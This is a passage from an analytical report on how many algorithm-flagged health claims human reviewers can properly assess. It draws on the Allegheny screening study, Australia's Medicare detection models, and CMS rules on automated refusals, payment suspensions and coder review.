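His second criticism is that if people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, a rule requiring them to do so falsely reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. The rule also shifts blame from the agency's leaders, who chose the tool and the workload, to the front-line employee who made the final decision. A health programme could answer questions about its software's error rate by saying that a nurse reviews each refusal, without measuring how many errors the nurses catch.

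Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to override a tool frequently. If an agency expects staff to reject much of a tool's advice because the tool is inaccurate, it should improve the tool or stop using it. He finds a similar problem in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it serves no purpose if judges may use it only to support a sentence they would have given anyway.

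He proposes that before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency should have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Some of Green's evidence applies poorly to claim auditing. Courts use risk tools to forecast what a defendant will do, and a judge may know little that would improve the forecast. A claim reviewer mostly checks what has already happened, such as whether a doctor signed an order or a therapist visited, and can often find the answer in the records. The evidence on explanations has also become more mixed. In the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from generative AI when its output came with explanations, but the analysis could not show that the explanations caused the difference.

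His demand for evidence is harder to rebut, because it stands even if reviewers sometimes catch mistakes. An agency with excellent reviewers could easily meet it.

### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's workers decide whether to send reports of abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's history with public services. The highest-risk reports were labelled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to send them for investigation.

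The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong information, often a zero where a family had a relevant history. Some of the scores workers saw were therefore too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

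The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports that would have received the mandatory label under a correct calculation, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The call workers also used their own judgement. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30 per cent of reports overall but almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case or provided other services in more than half of these underestimated reports, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This suggests the call workers had recognised real problems.

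Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that displayed the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that displayed it by mistake. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides. Below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of noticing overestimates. The equivalent in health auditing would be a reviewer who catches frauds the algorithm missed but fails to clear many of the honest providers it flagged.

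The workers had not discovered the software fault. But they could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so they could still see history that the tool had counted as zero. They also had time to check, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably contributed to the result, but the county had not varied them, so the study could not test the effect of each one. New employees who had always worked with a score might do less well.

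Green treated this study as an exception to the general pattern. But the conditions behind it are specific enough for an agency to copy, and many of the experiments he cites lacked them. Participants in those experiments often saw the same facts as the algorithm and had to guess when it was wrong.

### When review helps in a health audit

Like the call workers, a nurse who reviews a flagged claim often has information that the software lacks. The flag usually comes from billing data, and she has the patient's file. In the recovery audits that Shi studied, reviewers found no error in 57 per cent of the cases they read, even though their employers earned a fee only when the reviewers found one. The reviewers were willing to disagree with the software, but this figure does not show how many of their decisions were right.

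The file helps a reviewer only if she can interpret it. Many of the ZPIC auditors had no background in healthcare, and the theory of technology dominance predicts that such people will rely on the tool. Consistent with this, people in the experiments on human-AI combinations added most when they were better at the task than the AI. This pattern appeared across many different tasks, so it probably applies to health audits, though the size of the effect may be quite different for nurses reading home-care notes.

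A reviewer also needs the power to act on what she finds. The Allegheny result applies most directly to an audit office where reviewers can open the original records, have time to read them and can easily clear a flag. An office that gave its nurses only the tool's summary, or required a supervisor's signature for every clearance, should not expect the same success.

Even a skilled nurse with a complete file will repeat an error that is built into the payment rule. Michigan's error rates should not be applied to health claims, but a mistake like its averaging of wages could easily occur there. If an agency wrongly programmed its software and trained its staff to require a handwritten date with an electronic signature, the nurse would confirm every false flag for a missing date, and the tool would score very well on how often she agreed with it.

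The experiments with bank auditors and with predictions about teachers are only suggestive, because they identify mistakes that claim reviewers might make but don't show how often reviewers make them. The studies of AI testers and medical coders are also suggestive, but they bear on the use of language models to review files, which may soon matter more. A nurse can correct a billing algorithm because she has information from the file that the algorithm lacks. Once a language model has processed the same file, she loses that advantage and can improve on its draft only by interpreting the notes more accurately or reading pages it missed.

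## How many flagged cases can people properly review?

A nurse can correct a tool only if she has time to read the file, so an agency needs to know how many flags its reviewers can handle. It can estimate how many they will receive before it switches the tool on. For example, a programme might pay 100,000 providers, of whom 1 per cent are seriously non-compliant. If its tool catches 80 per cent of these 1,000 providers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,000, it will flag 800 non-compliant providers and 4,950 compliant ones. Only 13.9 per cent of these 5,750 flags will be right.

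The share is low because serious non-compliance is rare. Statisticians call the 1 per cent the base rate, and it enters the calculation like this:

Share of flags that are right = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)

With a base rate of 5 per cent, 46 per cent of the same tool's flags would be correct. If a vendor tested the tool on a group in which half the providers were known offenders, 94 per cent of the flags would be correct. An agency that relied on the vendor's figure would hire far too few reviewers.

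If a proper review takes 10 hours and a reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs about 38 reviewers.

### Careful and hurried review

If the agency employs only eight reviewers, they have about two hours for each case. They can read the summary and part of the file, but they cannot wait for missing records or speak to the provider.

If careful reviewers clear 90 per cent of the false positives and uphold 95 per cent of the correct flags, they produce 760 correct findings and 495 wrong ones. If hurried reviewers side with the tool whenever they are unsure, and so clear only 20 per cent of the false positives and uphold 99 per cent of the correct flags, they produce 792 correct findings and 3,960 wrong ones.

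The hurried office wrongly accuses 3,465 more compliant providers, but it also catches 32 more non-compliant ones. If it reported only how many of them it caught, it would seem to do slightly better with a fifth of the staff.

Hurried reviewers could also err the other way and clear every case they cannot prove quickly. This would protect compliant providers but let many offenders escape. Which way reviewers lean probably depends on their instructions and on how their employer earns money.

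### Raising the threshold

Many tools give each provider a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose the agency raises the threshold so that the tool catches 60 per cent of the non-compliant providers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It now flags 1,590 providers, of whom 600 (38 per cent) are non-compliant.

| Arrangement | Flags | Reviewers needed | Correct findings | Wrong findings |
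|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, careful review | 5,750 | 38 | 760 | 495 |
| Low threshold, hurried review | 5,750 | 8 | 792 | 3,960 |
| High threshold, careful review | 1,590 | 11 | 570 | 99 |

The higher threshold saves the work of about 28 careful reviewers and spares 3,960 compliant providers a review, but it misses 190 more non-compliant providers. Finding those 190 would take 41,600 hours, or about 219 hours each, compared with 28 hours for each of the 570 it does find.

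The value of the extra search depends on how much these providers overbill. If a reviewer costs $120,000 a year, the agency would spend about $17,500 to find each overbilling provider. If each of the 3,960 compliant providers also spent $1,000 assembling its records, the combined cost would more than double. The search might still be worthwhile if a typical offender overbilled by $200,000 a year and the agency could stop the overbilling.

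An agency that keeps the low threshold without enough staff finds fewer non-compliant providers than it would with the higher one. If 11 careful reviewers picked files at random from the 5,750, they would find only about 220 non-compliant providers in a year. With the higher threshold, they would find 570.

### Australia's detection models

Australia's health department faced this problem with its six Medicare detection models. In December 2023 it found more providers whose claims showed behaviour known to accompany fraud than its staff could assess, according to the ANAO. It built the AI-enabled model to pick out the riskier providers, tested a prototype in January 2024 and started using the model that July.

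Before any decision was made, officials looked through the models' output for signs of fraud or serious non-compliance. They could then analyse a case by hand. If they were still concerned, they had to refer it for further analysis and investigation.

In August 2025 the department examined the models' results for the previous two years. The table has seven rows because models 6 and 7 are versions of one model that the department used at different times.

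| Model | Flags | Flags reviewed | True positives | True positives as a share of reviewed flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI-enabled) | 597 | 82 | 18 | 22 per cent |
| 2 | 990 | 119 | 12 | 10 per cent |
| 3 | 600 | 287 | 251 | 87 per cent |
| 4 | 675 | 272 | 16 | 6 per cent |
| 5 | 1,016 | 345 | 158 | 46 per cent |
| 6 | 598 | 127 | 63 | 50 per cent |
| 7 | 344 | 87 | 41 | 47 per cent |

Staff reviewed 27 per cent of all flags, but only 14 per cent of those from the AI-enabled model. The true positives in this table include matters that were still awaiting analysis, so they should not be read as proven frauds. The AI-enabled model's true-positive rate of 22 per cent is also imprecise. Even if staff had chosen the 82 reviewed cases at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 32 per cent.

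The department told the auditors that comparing the models' rates was not appropriate, because each is designed to detect different behaviour and some frauds are harder to recognise from data. This objection is reasonable, since ten reviews that uncover one large fraud may be worth more than ten that uncover nine small billing errors.

A second analysis found that about 80 per cent of the providers the AI-enabled model flagged had not been flagged by any other model. This suggests that the model added something, but it is weak evidence without the true positive rate for those providers. A model that flagged providers at random would also flag many that the others had not.

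By December 2025 the AI-enabled model had contributed to eight matters that the department referred for preliminary analysis, with an estimated value of A$5.25 million. By February 2026, staff had confirmed one as potential fraud and four as potential non-compliance, and three were awaiting analysis. The department had recovered no money. It said that other cases the system flagged had already reached it through other routes, such as tip-offs. The eight matters drew on the results of several models, so nobody can tell how much of the A$5.25 million to credit to AI.

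### Was the department right to replace the model?

In December 2025 the department concluded that all its models "performed well" but that the AI-enabled one was a "drain on the resources", because it produced more cases for staff to assess by hand. The department switched to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. The estimate for a provider might rise with the number of long consultations it bills. The department could set a probability threshold to control how many providers the model flagged.

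There was a good case for limiting the number of flags. Staff had not reviewed 313 of the flags from model 3, and the flags they had reviewed from that model were right about four times as often as those from the AI-enabled model. If the cases were of similar value, an hour spent reviewing model 3's flags would have achieved much more than an hour spent on the AI-enabled model's.

The case for limiting the AI-enabled model is weaker. Models 2, 4 and 5 each produced more flags over the two years, though they may have been running for longer. Staff made 17 reviews for each true positive from model 4, compared with four to five for the AI-enabled model. On these figures, there is more reason to limit model 4, unless it detected something especially serious.

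The AI-enabled model's cases may also have been unusually valuable. The eight matters had an average estimated value of about A$657,000, whereas the department raised an average debt of about A$11,800 per identified case of Medicare fraud or non-compliance in 2024–25. The first figure is an estimate rather than a debt raised, and eight matters are too few to establish a pattern, but the gap was large enough to investigate before replacing the model.

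Even a rough calculation would have helped. The division responsible for provider compliance has a budget of A$42.77 million and about 358 staff, or roughly A$119,000 per person. At 10 hours a case, reviewing the AI-enabled model's 515 remaining flags would have taken three to four people a year and cost about A$410,000, less than the estimated value of one average matter. At 50 hours a case, it would have cost about A$2 million, or the estimated value of three average matters. Investigations and court cases would add to these costs, and the department might recover only part of what it claimed.

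The ANAO found that the department had not assessed the costs and benefits of the switch, compared how well the two models worked, or compared the number of flags with the staff available. After an earlier audit recommended costing its compliance work, the department built a cost model and closed the recommendation in 2021, but it did not keep the model up to date.

The department was therefore right to want control over the number of flags, but it could not show that replacing this model was the best way to gain that control. Many machine-learning models also produce a score, so setting a score threshold on the existing model might have been enough. The replacement may still prove better, since it targets the same behaviour and the number of cases it flags is easy to adjust. The department has not decided whether to retrain the old model, and it plans to use other AI-enabled models against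 complex fraud.

The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, which has more than 50,000 members according to its submission to the auditors (RACGP, 2026), had a different objection. *‘Significant concerns’ over AI use for Medicare compliance* (Attwooll, 2026) reports that the college asked the department to avoid using AI for compliance where possible and feared that unchecked use would lead to unnecessary targeting of GPs. Avoiding AI would not have solved this problem. Standard statistical models produced 696 of the 760 false positives in the department's analysis, and two of those models had worse rates than the AI-enabled model. The college's concern applies to any tool that flags more people than staff can review.

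### A measure that rewards hurried review

The department measures its compliance work partly by the percentage of completed audits, practitioner reviews and investigations that find non-compliance. The ANAO criticised this measure because it does not show whether the department is protecting the integrity of health payments.

The measure could also encourage poor reviews. In the invented programme, careful reviewers find non-compliance in 22 per cent of cases at the low threshold and 42 per cent at the high one. Hurried reviewers find it in 83 per cent, because their wrong findings count as successes. An agency can avoid this only if it also measures how often its reviewers' findings are correct.

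### Gaps in the department's records

The department's documents did not clearly show which AI it was using. In November 2025 it told the ANAO that 12 machine-learning models supported its compliance work, and in December it listed four AI tools. In February 2026 it explained that it had replaced its one AI-enabled model two months earlier.

It had not fully documented why it chose that model or how it trained it. Staff did not consistently record whether users had checked the output, and managers gave some approvals only verbally. Before early 2026, some model changes went live without technical approval or testing. If the number of flags had suddenly doubled, reviewers might not have known whether doctors or the software had changed.

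The department also had no measures of bias. In its November 2024 risk assessment, it rated unfair discrimination as a low risk, partly because staff reviewed the output before acting. But a reviewer who reads one file at a time cannot easily see that a model flags rural doctors, say, twice as often as city doctors. The department has drafted a framework that would raise an alert when a group is over-represented, but it cannot use this framework for the detection system until it approves the necessary software.

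Monitoring relied mostly on informal, irregular analysis of users' feedback. The department was planning real-time monitoring but still did not have it in place in August 2026. It had rated the system's ethical risk as low, although the system used personal information, so it skipped the more detailed questions about privacy and legal risk. A privacy assessment in May 2026 identified high-risk factors.

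The department did some of the groundwork well. It saved the data from each run and every version of the code, so it can reproduce past results. It could therefore still run the old and new models on the same claims and have staff review a sample from each. The system predated most of the Australian government's rules on AI, many of which were not yet binding.

The department agreed to all three of the auditors' recommendations. It promised to include legal risks in its assessments, to let AI projects proceed only with recorded approvals, and to review its cyber security policies. It also agreed to assess the risks of AI in healthcare, including its use by providers to prepare claims. The auditors suggested that the department consider which uses of AI deserve a benefits assessment, but their recommendations do not require it to match the number of flags to its staff.

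### Hiring more reviewers

The most direct way to reduce a backlog is to hire more people. The Australian government has allocated A$146.8 million over four years to strengthen Medicare integrity work in the health department and Services Australia. The department is also building new data models to find common patterns of non-compliant claiming, according to Gilchrist Connell's *Medicare Under The Microscope* (2026). The law firm expects more doctors to face reviews and audits as a result. The new money will reduce the backlog only if the number of reviewers grows faster than the number of flags.

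California had not begun to investigate 26,000 of the 28,000 highest-risk providers in its Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, according to state auditor figures reported in CalMatters' *California falls short on Medi-Cal fraud, state report says* (2026). The health department disputes the auditor's report, saying that it relies on isolated anecdotes and ignores data showing that the department's controls work. If each case took 10 hours, reviewing all 26,000 would occupy 173 reviewers for a year.

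### Choosing fewer cases

US Medicare concentrates on the most serious cases. The programme integrity centre at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has about 500 staff for 4 to 5 million claims a day, so it uses models to decide where to look, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*.

Senior staff at CMS's Fraud Defense Operations Center decide the highest-risk cases in two three-hour meetings a week. CMS expects suspensions to quadruple within six months because of a new power to exclude providers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Messick*. If the same meetings had to handle four times as many cases, each case would get a quarter of the time on average. ExecutiveGov also reports that analysts, rather than AI tools, remain responsible for final payment decisions, which makes their review time especially important.

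An agency can also change how much evidence it needs before it acts on a flag. Jeneen Iwugo, acting director of the programme integrity centre at CMS, told FedScoop that before 2025 the agency usually declined to act if there was any legal risk, but now weighs that risk against the possible reward. The new approach should catch more fraud, but it could stop payments to more providers that follow the rules, even with the same software.

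### Checking quickly before reviewing fully

A short first check can remove many false positives before anyone requests records. Suppose screeners in the invented programme spend an hour on each of the 5,750 flags, checking the provider's history and making a telephone call. They clear 70 per cent of the false positives and mistakenly clear 5 per cent of the non-compliant providers. That leaves 2,245 cases for full review, and the agency needs about 19 people in total instead of 38.

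If the full review is as accurate as before, it produces 722 correct findings and about 149 wrong ones. There will probably be more wrong findings than that, because the screener will have cleared the easiest cases and the remaining false positives will be harder to recognise. Even if the full review still produced all 495 of its original wrong findings, the agency would have halved its staff and lost only 38 correct findings.

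First checks work best when one fact can show whether a case needs a full investigation. CalMatters reported that one Medi-Cal transport provider claimed to have driven 35 people in a day, including nine who each travelled more than 340 miles. Those nine trips alone would total more than 3,000 miles in a single vehicle, so a screener could see within minutes that the case deserved a full investigation. A doctor who bills for unusually long consultations needs a slower review because the explanation may be in the patients' notes.

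### Letting software close cases

Software could also close some flags without a person. For example, it could have cleared the new home-care agency whose growth a ZPIC questioned by checking when the agency opened. Automatic closure is less dangerous for providers than the automatic findings in Michigan, because its mistakes favour the provider. But the programme can lose money through those mistakes, and dishonest providers may learn to exploit the rule. An owner who knew that the software cleared new agencies could open another one each year.

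A backlog leaves cases unreviewed, much as automatic closure does, except that nobody has chosen which ones to drop. An agency that closes cases deliberately can check what it is missing. If its software closed 3,000 flags and reviewers found five non-compliant providers in a random sample of 100 of them, the agency could estimate that it had missed about 150. It could then tighten the closure rule or decide that finding those providers would cost too much.

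## Which audit decisions need a qualified person?

Software can also decide against a provider, which is riskier for the provider than closing a flag. Medicare's rules allow software to make some of these decisions and reserve others for people with particular qualifications.

### When software may refuse a claim

US Medicare contractors follow the Program Integrity Manual. CMS's *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024), in force since January 2025, lets them decide a claim by automated review of electronic information, without anyone reading the medical record.

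An automated refusal must rest on "clear policy", which means a statute, regulation or coverage decision that specifies when a service will always be uncovered, wrongly coded or improperly billed. A computer can apply a coverage decision that excludes a procedure in all circumstances, but it cannot apply the homebound rule in the same way, because a claim does not record how much effort the patient needs to leave the house.

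The manual also allows automatic refusals under "medically unlikely edits", which cap the units of a service that one provider can bill for one patient in a day. Ideally, the cap is the highest number of units that would appear on the vast majority of correct claims. A few correct claims will exceed it, so providers can report extra units that were medically necessary. Software can also catch apparent typing errors, such as a bill for 10,000 blood cultures for one patient in one day.

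Where clear policy exists, a Medicare Administrative Contractor may refuse a claim without opening the records the provider attached. This avoids a pointless review if the programmer has translated the policy into code correctly, but if the code is wrong, no reviewer will see the records that might have exposed the mistake.

The rules are stricter for software that only estimates which claims are likely to be wrong. CMS encourages MACs to use such screening tools but forbids them to refuse a claim simply because it fails a single screening criterion. A reviewer must decide each claim individually. When data analysis suggests that a provider is billing wrongly, the MAC must check a "probe" sample, generally of 20 to 40 claims, before committing significant resources to the case.

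### What clinical review judgment means

Only a licensed medical professional may decide from the records whether care was medically necessary. She must use "clinical review judgment", which the manual defines as two steps. She first combines everything in the file, including progress notes, test results and medications, into a picture of the patient over time. She then decides whether the patient met the policy's requirements.

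In the Tarn Lane example, the nurse would compare the note about the walk to the corner shop with the notes from the weeks before and after it, and then decide whether the man was still homebound. A reviewer who treated the walk alone as proof, or who read only the passages a language model had marked, would have skipped that comparison.

Clinical review judgment cannot make up for poor records, and a reviewer cannot use it to override a policy. If a policy contains an absolute term such as "never" or "only if", the reviewer cannot make exceptions. Suppose Medicare covers an operation only if physiotherapy has failed. A nurse who finds no record of physiotherapy must refuse payment, even if she is convinced the patient needed the operation.

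Reviewers have some freedom in how they establish the facts. Medicare pays for certain anti-rejection drugs only if the patient has had an organ transplant, which may have been many years earlier. If repeated requests fail to produce the hospital's record, the reviewer may accept the old claim for the operation as evidence. A contractor that needs to know who wrote an unsigned note must ask whether the provider wants to submit a signed statement within 20 days. A tool that searched the file for a transplant record or a signature would correctly report both as missing, but refusing payment for that reason alone could be wrong.

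The required qualifications depend on the decision and the contractor. MACs must use registered nurses, therapists or doctors for coverage decisions, with an exception for some practical nurses already in the job. RACs must use certified coders for coding decisions. UPICs, which investigate fraud, may choose whether to use certified coders, and their contracts set their reviewers' credentials. The manual's requirement to measure how far reviewers agree with one another lists MACs and RACs but not UPICs. Individual contracts may be stricter, but the manual gives UPICs the most latitude on these points even though their cases can lead to prosecution.

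### Suspending payments on a credible allegation of fraud

A payment suspension can stop a provider's income before anyone has calculated an overpayment. The federal regulation *Suspension of Payment, Recovery of Overpayments, and Repayment of Scholarships and Loans* (eCFR) allows CMS to suspend payments if it finds a "credible allegation of fraud" after consulting the inspector general.

The allegation can come from any source, and the regulation expressly lists "claims data mining". Software can therefore supply the allegation, as long as the allegation has "indicia of reliability", a phrase the regulation does not define. A call to a fraud hotline is not sufficient without further evidence, according to Mondaq's *DOJ-HHS False Claims Act Working Group*, but the regulation does not require further evidence for a pattern in the data.

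The manual adds some protection. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2026) requires a case-by-case decision based on "review and analysis of the allegation and facts". The UPIC must discuss the case with CMS and submit its findings in writing. CMS then makes the decision and is responsible for it under the regulation. A high risk score alone cannot meet these requirements. CMS's *Updates to Chapters 4 and Exhibit 16 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2026) also requires screening for leads from the UPIC's own data analysts.

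Medicaid has a similar test, and CMS's training for it, *Credible Allegations of Fraud* (2015), gives an example of sufficient evidence. A state finds a suspicious pattern during an audit, then follows it up with data mining and patient interviews. This is a much better basis for a suspension than an unusual growth rate, because the patients can say whether they received the care.

Even with a credible allegation, CMS may find good cause not to suspend payments, or to end a suspension early:

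- Law enforcement has asked CMS not to suspend payments because this could compromise an investigation.
- The suspension would restrict patients' access to care so badly that it endangered life or health.
- Another remedy, such as reviewing claims before payment, would protect Medicare's money faster or more effectively.
- CMS decides that the suspension is not in Medicare's best interests.

Billing data can help with these decisions but cannot settle them. For a rural hospice with 40 patients, an official would need to find out whether any other hospice nearby had the staff to take them.

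CMS must reconsider good cause every 180 days. After 18 months it must normally end the suspension, unless the inspector general is considering administrative action or the Justice Department asks in writing for more time. Under the manual, UPICs are to recommend that CMS give providers no advance notice of a fraud suspension. If CMS agrees, the provider learns of the suspension when it starts or up to five days later, and can submit a rebuttal only then. An innocent explanation therefore comes too late to prevent the suspension unless the UPIC finds it independently.

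### The Los Angeles hospices

Lawyers for providers doubt that CMS always assesses cases this carefully. Frier Levitt's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Are Reshaping Provider Risk in 2026* claims that in practice a billing pattern that the algorithm flags as "wrong" can be enough for CMS to act. The firm has an interest in stressing the risk, but recent suspensions in California show why providers are worried.

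In April 2026, federal authorities suspended payments to 447 hospices and 23 home-care agencies in Southern California (National Law Review, *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts*). The suspensions reportedly relied in part on AI-assisted reviews of billing data (Duane Morris, *U.S. Government Puts Fraud And Abuse Focus On Hospice Care In California*, 2026). By mid-May, CMS was reporting suspensions of 773 hospices and 23 home-care agencies in Los Angeles, with $70 million withheld, or about $88,000 each on average (Luhby, *Trump administration pauses new hospice and home health providers’ enrollment in Medicare*, 2026).

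CMS had reason to look closely at the area because, earlier that April, the Justice Department had announced the arrest of eight people over an alleged $50 million fraud that included sham hospices. CMS also uses patients' complaints and referrals from providers, states and law enforcement, according to Home Health Care News' *Inside CMS’ Efforts to Identify and Stop Hospice Fraud* (2026), so it may have had evidence beyond the billing data.

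But it is hard to assess hundreds of providers individually in a few weeks. Senior staff at CMS's fraud centre meet for six hours a week to decide the highest-risk cases. If they had decided all 470 suspensions over four weeks of meetings, they would have spent about three minutes on each. Analysts may have prepared the cases thoroughly, and one piece of evidence may cover several hospices with the same owner. CMS could help settle the question by publishing how many of the suspended providers it later cleared.

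### Two thousand coders for Medicare Advantage

In Medicare Advantage, CMS pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. A Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audit checks whether medical records support those diagnoses. The insurer must repay any overpayment, but the work is similar to a provider audit because a coder has to decide whether a patient's chart supports a code.

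CMS is years behind with these audits. It estimates improper payments in Medicare Advantage at $23.9 billion for 2026, or 5.7 per cent, according to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*, yet its last significant recovery from a RADV audit concerned payments for 2007. In May 2025 the agency announced a plan to complete the audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. Software would flag unsupported diagnoses, and medical coders would verify the flags manually. CMS (2025) set out how much the work would grow:

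| | Before | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Medical coders | 40 | About 2,000 by September 2025 |
| Insurance plans audited per year | About 60 | About 550 |
| Records audited per plan | 35 | 35 to 200 |

The increase in coders roughly matched the increase in audits. Under the old arrangement, 40 coders shared about 2,100 records a year, or about 53 each. If every plan had the maximum sample, 2,000 coders would share 110,000 records, or 55 each. The original 40 coders alone would have up to 2,750 each. But CMS also wanted to finish seven years of audits in less than a year, so the coders would have had to work much faster or rely heavily on the software.

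The plan soon fell behind schedule. In a memo to insurers dated 27 January, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), CMS said it was still several years behind. After insurers complained, CMS gave them five months to submit records instead of the planned three. It had not yet acquired the AI, which it described as a support tool for coders and promised to test fully before using in audits. The memo does not give the number of coders, so it does not show whether CMS hired the 2,000.

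Under the memo, certified human coders will make all coding decisions that could result in an overpayment determination. This protects insurers from overpayment findings made by software alone. It does not clearly prevent the software from accepting a diagnosis by itself, since accepting one would not lead to an overpayment finding. If the software wrongly accepted many diagnoses, Medicare would lose money and insurers would have no reason to complain.

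Software already influences which members' records the coders review. To be eligible for the 2020 audit, a member must rank in the top quarter on at least one of two models that predict which diagnoses will fail an audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). The threshold was the top tenth in the 2018 and 2019 audits.

Insurers had until 28 August 2026 to submit records for the 2020 audit, so CMS missed its early 2026 deadline. It plans to start new audits about every three months. If it takes one payment year at a time, the audit for 2024 will open around April 2027, and insurers will have until about September to send the records.

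Crowell & Moring's earlier note, *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026), concludes that CMS is largely going ahead with its strategy. That is a fair description of the number of audits, but the promise about human coders will be harder to keep, because a large backlog and a small staff would pressure coders to accept the tool's answers.

### Australia's 80/20 rule and peer review

Australia's Medicare has an unusually exact rule for doctors who see very many patients. Under the Health Insurance Act 1973 and its regulations, a general practitioner who provides 80 or more attendances on each of 20 or more days in a year has a "prescribed pattern of services", which the law treats as inappropriate practice. In a ten-hour day without breaks, 80 patients would get seven and a half minutes each.

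Software can count a doctor's attendances from the claims, and nobody has to show that any particular consultation was poor. But the doctor can argue that there were exceptional circumstances, such as an unusual event that increased the need for care, or a lack of other medical services for the doctor's patients. For example, the only doctor in a flooded town might see 90 people a day for three weeks. A person would have to judge whether those patients could have gone anywhere else.

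Such cases go to the Professional Services Review, an agency that also handles suspected inappropriate practice that counting cannot establish, such as when a doctor bills 30 long consultations a day but writes only two lines of notes for each. The agency's director can drop the case, negotiate an agreement with the doctor, or refer the case to a committee of fellow practitioners. The committee considers whether the conduct would be unacceptable to the general body of the doctor's profession. If it finds inappropriate practice, a separate authority decides the consequences, which can include repayment and temporary disqualification from Medicare.

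The 80/20 rule sets an exact limit for doctors, but it can catch a fast, competent doctor and miss a careless one who stops at 79 patients a day. Peer review can address both problems, but it is slower, and a doctor cannot know in advance precisely what a committee will accept. The exceptional-circumstances defence is a good compromise because the count identifies the cases that need an explanation, and the doctor's peers judge whether the explanation is good enough.

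### A test for dividing decisions

These examples suggest that software should decide against a provider by itself only if the rule is exact, the data contain all the facts the rule depends on, and a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse. If the rule is vague or the data are incomplete, someone with relevant training has to make the judgement. If the consequences are severe, a person should hear the provider's explanation even when the rule is exact, as in Australia.

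| | Duplicate bill | Disputed home-care visit | Payment suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| How exact is the rule? | Exact | Exact on whether the visit happened, but not on whether the patient was homebound | Vague |
| Do the data suffice? | Usually | No | No |
| How severe is a mistake? | One small payment, easily corrected | Small, unless the auditor extrapolates | Possibly the closure of the business |
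| Who should decide? | Software, with a person for disputes | An investigator or a nurse, depending on the dispute | A senior official, using an investigator's evidence |

Suppose a laboratory bills twice for the same $30 blood test on the same day. Software can easily find the match and refuse the second claim. But the doctor may have repeated the test to see whether a treatment was working, so the laboratory needs a way to mark genuine repeats and a person to contact if the software still refuses one. If the laboratory submitted 4,000 duplicates and the agency suspected fraud, the possible consequences would be much more serious, so an investigator would have to find out whether the cause was dishonesty or a faulty billing system.

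In the home-care case, a patient might say the nurse never came on 3 March, while the agency says she stayed for 40 minutes. An investigator could interview both and check the nurse's other appointments that day. If the nurse did come but the auditor doubts the patient was homebound, a clinician should decide. The reviewer also needs to know whether the programme will extrapolate from the result, as the UPIC did with Tarn Lane, because the decision may then cost the provider far more than one payment.

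A payment suspension clearly needs a person. Waiting for one can be expensive, but a week of checking is usually worth its cost. If an agency bills $100,000 a month and all its claims are fraudulent, Medicare would lose about $23,000 during a week spent phoning patients. If the agency is honest, a 180-day suspension would withhold about $590,000. CMS would eventually release the money, but the agency might have lost its nurses by then.

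If the owner is about to disappear or the agency is suddenly submitting millions of dollars in claims, a senior official could suspend payments immediately and require an investigator to complete the checks within days. The regulation also allows CMS to suspend only part of the payments, which might let the agency keep paying its staff in the meantime.

### The case against discretion

There is a good argument for leaving fewer of these decisions to people. Two nurses may read the same notes and disagree about whether the patient was homebound. A reviewer may be more lenient towards a former employer. Large providers can also send doctors and lawyers to dispute each finding. An exact rule leaves little to argue about, which protects providers that cannot afford lawyers. It also protects honest reviewers from pressure, since they can say they have no power to waive it.

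Written criteria can reduce inconsistency without removing judgement. CMS allows its contractors to write internal guidelines that specify what information reviewers should examine and what they should conclude from it. For home care, a guideline could require the nurse to read the therapist's notes for the whole period and record every outing and how long the patient took to recover. Two nurses who followed it would at least base their decisions on the same facts.

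The agency could then measure whether the guideline had worked. Suppose two nurses review the same 100 files and agree on 90. That sounds impressive, but if each finds 10 payments improper, they would agree on about 82 files by chance. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The nurses achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance, so the guideline probably needs more work.

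Criteria cannot remove all disagreement when the policy is vague. A contractor could make its nurses agree by telling them that anyone who walks 200 metres is not homebound. But this would replace Medicare's standard with a new one, and the manual forbids internal guidelines that create or change CMS policy. It would also be unfair to a patient who could walk that far only by exhausting himself. Agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since a mistaken guideline can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

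Written criteria are also a weak defence against deliberate favouritism. A reviewer who wanted to help a provider run by a friend could complete every step and still exaggerate how ill the patients were. The agency running the audit could detect this only if a second reviewer, with no connection to the provider, read some of the same files.

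## What do the law and auditing standards require of human oversight?

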